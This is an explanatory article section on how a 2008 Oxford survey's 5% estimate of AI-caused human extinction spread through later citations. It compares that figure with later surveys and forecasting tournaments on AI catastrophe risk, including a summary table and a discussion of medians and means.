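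The spreadsheet also has errors. It lists the 2015 report's estimate of an infinite impact from synthetic biology as 0.0001%, which is a hundred times too low. Its upper limit for pandemics, attributed to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, is a hundred times higher than the one in Rowe and Beard's summary, and the summary's figure fits the arithmetic. Aird noted that he had not properly read either work. He had read the survey, and he copied its medians correctly.

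The spreadsheet has a column of subjective quality weights, though it is unclear who filled them in. The survey has a weight of 10, forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus have 3, and most other estimates have 1. Among the eight estimates of total risk that the spreadsheet converts to a common scale, the survey has more weight than the other seven combined, which is a lot for a poll with an unknown number of respondents. However, applying the weights would lower the average of the eight only slightly, from 18.2% to about 17.5% per century.

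In 2026 a general reference article online still listed the survey's 5% estimate for human extinction from AI. The one-line entry mentions the Future of Humanity Institute and the year 2100, but omits the survey's caveats and the fact that its median estimate for nanotechnology weapons was also 5%.

### How repetition added authority

All of these figures come from one set of forms filled in at a conference in July 2008. Nobody added respondents or repeated the questions, so later citations made the estimates better known but added no evidence for them. The later works can still look like additional evidence, especially when a list includes both the survey and a report that used it, or describes both as expert opinion.

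Most of these writers were open about the survey's limits, though. Bostrom, Millett and Snyder-Beattie, and Rowe and Beard all warned readers about them. Aird gave few caveats for individual estimates but linked to the original. Writers were most likely to omit the warnings when they mentioned the survey only in an endnote or a single line.

Later writers also used the survey because there was little else to cite. Pamlin and Armstrong did not cite it for nuclear war or natural pandemics, though it gave medians for both. For those risks they had studies of nuclear deterrence, nuclear winter, influenza deaths and the spread of disease. They used the survey mainly for technologies that did not yet exist or were at an early stage. They argued that a rough number might prompt someone to produce a better one, while giving none could leave the danger neglected.

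Rowe and Beard accept that such surveys can be a first step where there is very little information, but warn that an overconfident number can do more harm than no number. Pamlin and Armstrong's choice seems reasonable for AI, because they gave a wide range and said how weak the evidence was. That defence doesn't apply to unknown risks, because the survey had no estimate of those risks for Pamlin and Armstrong to use.

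## How the 5% compares with later surveys and forecasts

Since 2008, researchers have asked AI specialists, forecasters and lecture audiences similar questions. The median answers range from below 1% to about 70%, and several are 5%.

### Conference-goers and audiences

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a larger poll that Bostrom helped run in 2012 and 2013. Of the 549 people contacted, 170 answered. Respondents were asked to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. On average, they gave 18% to the worst, "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

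The average was 24% among people who had attended two Oxford conferences on human-level AI, 18% among those from a conference on the philosophy of AI, 8% among the field's most-cited authors, and 6% among members of the Greek AI association. Müller or Bostrom had hosted the conference-goers, who were much more likely to reply than the other two groups. The Oxford group supplied 72 of the 170 answers, and giving all four groups equal weight would lower the overall average to 14%.

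Müller and Bostrom suspected that sceptics had not answered their survey. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, told them he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". They picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them to answer, but only three did. Those three answers gave no sign that non-respondents expected human-level AI later than respondents did. Müller and Bostrom compared only the predicted dates, though, not the estimated probability of catastrophe.

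*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reported much higher estimates. It surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk that Nate Soares gave in March about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. The physicist Greg Kestin questioned him on stage. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Among the 89 of about 180 attendees whose before-and-after answers could be matched, the median rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band.

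Kestin and Soares think self-selection is a likely reason these estimates were so far above those of AI researchers, since people had chosen to attend a talk with a provocative title. They also mention the different populations, the "unimpeded" assumption, the answer bands, and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys. They do not estimate how much each contributed.

Their study bears on the LessWrong dispute over whether worried people come to such events or become worried by learning about the subject. Estimates were already high before the talk and were not significantly related to how much people had heard about AI risk, which suggests that self-selection mattered more than knowledge. But after the talk, nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates,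 and none raised them. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the poll was anonymous.

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, polled attendees beforehand. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median chance of extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, from any cause, was 25%. That is not far above the Oxford median of 19% for extinction alone. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, so including disempowerment may account for much of the difference.

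### AI researchers

AI Impacts has run a series of surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. The first, in 2016, had 352 respondents. Their median estimate was a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, assuming that machines eventually outperform people at every task.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found the same median in a 2023 survey answered by 2,778 researchers, 15% of those contacted. They also asked each respondent one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The question that gave future AI advances as the cause received 1,321 answers, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The version that added "within the next 100 years" had a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. The question that gave human inability to control advanced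 AI as the cause had a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%.

The 10% is odd, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause a catastrophe, and the narrower event can't be more likely than the wider one. A difference between the groups is an unlikely explanation, since Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random and the medians were also 5% and 10% in 2022. A few words in the question doubled the median, possibly because of unpacking bias, since they name a specific cause.

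AI Impacts has better evidence than Sandberg and Bostrom that its result was not due to worried people being more likely to respond. The invitation to its 2023 survey described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". Among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was still 5%. Nonrespondents could still differ from respondents in other ways. Another survey took place in 2024, but AI Impacts still listed its results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

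Experts also disagree strongly about AI risk, even though the medians match. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in AI and got 111 responses. Field asked how far they agreed with nine statements, rather than asking for probabilities. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Their answers tended to cluster around two views of AI, as a controllable tool or as an agent that people might not be able to control.

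Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew the least about AI safety concepts, and suggested that explaining those concepts better might help. The data can't show that knowledge causes concern, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme.

### People who work on AI safety

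In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. The median answer was 30% and the mean about 40%. In the other question, he gave too little technical safety research as the cause, and the median was 20%.

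Aird, who had compiled the spreadsheet of risk estimates, was surprised that these numbers were so much higher than most earlier ones, including those from 2008. He pointed out that the Oxford participants had estimated only the risk of extinction from superintelligent AI before 2100, but he guessed that they would have considered this more than half of all existential risk from AI. If so, they would have put the total below 10%, less than a third of Bensinger's higher median. The total would reach even Bensinger's lower median of 20% only if the 5% made up just a quarter of it.

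Aird also considered chance, pessimists being more likely to reply, and respondents being influenced by knowing that Bensinger thought the risk was high. He remained puzzled because he would not have expected these effects to be so large. MIRI's staff were especially pessimistic, but they don't explain the gap, because the median was still 26% without them and the people who gave no affiliation.

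Another survey from around the same time casts some doubt on the 30%. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett got 75 responses from people working on AI safety and governance, some of them at the same organisations. The respondents' median estimate was about 10% for an existential catastrophe due to AI, and about 5% for one in the next 50 years. Answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. Bensinger noted that the survey form had 14 answer choices below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal.

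Public estimates by individuals are about as far apart. Field cites the prominent AI researchers Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. Unlike a survey, such estimates can't show how common a view is.

### Forecasting tournaments and panels

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 89 specialists and 80 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on short-range questions. Participants made forecasts, wrote down their reasons and revised their forecasts after discussing them in teams. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to reward the most accurate ones, so on long-range questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting what others would forecast.

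*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that AI experts gave a median 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38%. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 6% for specialists and 1% for superforecasters. The corresponding Oxford figures were higher, at 5% for AI and 19% for any cause.

Neither group is clearly more trustworthy. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. AI risk is a prominent concern in that movement, so the experts may have been unusually worried for their fields. Superforecasters, however, earned their reputation mostly on short-range political and economic questions. Some participants also complained of careless answers and doubted that everyone counted as a superforecaster was one. Forecasting closed a month before ChatGPT was released.

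More discussion did not resolve the disagreement. In a follow-up project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views. The concerned group estimated a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics estimated 0.12%.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel, LEAP, about the risk of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert estimate of this risk by 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

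The best comparison is with the Oxford median for at least a billion deaths from AI, because a tenth of the world's population is now a little over 800 million people. That median was also 5%, which falls between the panel's two figures. The panel's 10% is not comparable with the Oxford extinction estimate, because a catastrophe that leaves 90% of people alive is far from extinction.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Noetel (2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 AI experts, the kind of structured questioning that Beard and colleagues wanted. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. But a summary of the study, *New paper*, defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm. A costly cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify, so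 these results cannot confirm or refute an estimate of extinction risk.

### Is the recurring 5% a replication?

The following table lists the studies by the year in which people answered. Results are medians unless marked otherwise.

| Study | Who answered | Outcome and period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Conference participants, number not reported | Human extinction from superintelligent AI before 2100 | 5% |
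| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 of 549 AI researchers and conference-goers | Existential catastrophe in the long run, if human-level AI exists | Mean 18% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 AI researchers | Extremely bad long-run outcome, if AI outperforms people at every task | 5% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 of about 117 people working on AI risk | Drastic loss of the future's value because AI does not do what its deployers want, no deadline | 30%; mean about 40% |
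| Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, 2021 | 75 AI safety and governance researchers | Existential catastrophe due to AI, no deadline | 10%; mean 23% |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | AI experts, from a group of 89 specialists | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | 80 superforecasters | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI, no deadline | 5%; mean 16.2% |
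| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 655 AI researchers | The same, within 100 years | 5%; mean 14.4% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 661 AI researchers | Extinction or severe disempowerment from loss of control of AI, no deadline | 10%; mean 19.4% |
| Field, 2025 | 111 of 1,090 people with AI experience | Agreement that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% agreed; no probability |
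| Noetel, 2025 | 272 AI experts | At least a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, within five years | Above 10% for 18 of 24 AI risks |
| Summit on Existential Security, 2026 | 59 attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25%; mean 34% |
| Kestin and Soares, 2026 | 89 of about 180 people at a talk | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI, if companies are largely unimpeded | 40–60% before the talk |
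| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI experts on the LEAP panel, number not given | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

None of these later studies put the same question to similar people, so none is a replication of the Oxford survey. The 2022 tournament's question was the closest, since it was also about human extinction from AI by 2100 and did not assume that powerful AI would arrive. The median was 3% among domain experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The later medians of exactly 5% came from different questions.

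Most of these differences should raise the AI Impacts estimates. The AI Impacts surveys covered outcomes other than extinction, most of their questions had no deadline, and some assumed that very capable AI would exist. AI researchers who answered 5% to these questions would presumably have given the same or a lower number to the Oxford question. The question with a 100-year limit is the closest match, but it also covered severe disempowerment. AI Impacts acknowledges that literal extinction may account for only a small part of what its respondents had in mind. The researchers may therefore have been less worried about extinction than the Oxford participants, even though the medians match.

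Estimates of extinction risk can rise substantially when forecasters assume that powerful AI will arrive. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk by 2100 more than quadrupled when they assumed that human-level or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070. The effect may have been smaller for the 2008 Oxford participants. Sandberg and Bostrom polled 35 people at another conference in 2011, and the median respondent gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. If the 2008 participants gave superintelligent AI at least a 50% chance of arriving before 2100, assuming its arrival would have raised a 5% estimate to 10% at most.

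People's preference for round numbers also makes it easy for groups with somewhat different views to have the same median. The AI Impacts data suggest that many people chose exactly 5%. AI Impacts calculated that even if the least worried people had dropped out of its survey, including them would have left its medians for extinction or disempowerment at 5%.

In an experiment by Karger and colleagues, college graduates with no special knowledge of the subject also gave a median of 5% for existential risk from AI when asked for a percentage. Another group first saw the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million, which is about 750,000 times lower.

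AI Impacts doubts that its respondents meant such tiny numbers. Those who did could have entered 0% or 1%, and researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than the others'. These points reasonably support the view that AI researchers take the risk seriously, but they do little to show that 5% is more accurate than 2% or 10%.

Later respondents may also have known the earlier numbers. The background material for the 2022 tournament listed seven previous estimates of AI risk, and four of them were 5%. Another was "0 to 10%", the same range as in Pamlin and Armstrong's report, which had used the Oxford survey as a source. One participant suspected that people were reluctant to go above the best-known high estimates, which were around 10%.

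### Medians and means

The AI researchers' median estimate for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, but the distribution of estimates changed. The mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

The mean is usually higher than the median in these surveys because a minority give very large estimates. Three people who answer 1%, 5% and 42% have a median of 5% and a mean of 16%, close to the figures from the 1,321 researchers in 2023. The mean is the better estimate of the risk for someone who considers every respondent equally likely to be right, because it takes into account how high the minority's estimates are. However, a few careless answers can distort the mean more easily than the median.

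The Oxford survey's 5% is a median and Müller and Bostrom's 18% is a mean, so the higher figure is not evidence that experts became more worried. If the Oxford answers were as skewed as those of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, their unpublished mean would have been about 16%, but they may have been much less skewed.

Some readers also mistake a median probability for a share of people. At least half of the experts in the first AI Impacts survey gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more, but Astral Codex Ten wrote that 5% of them predicted such an outcome.
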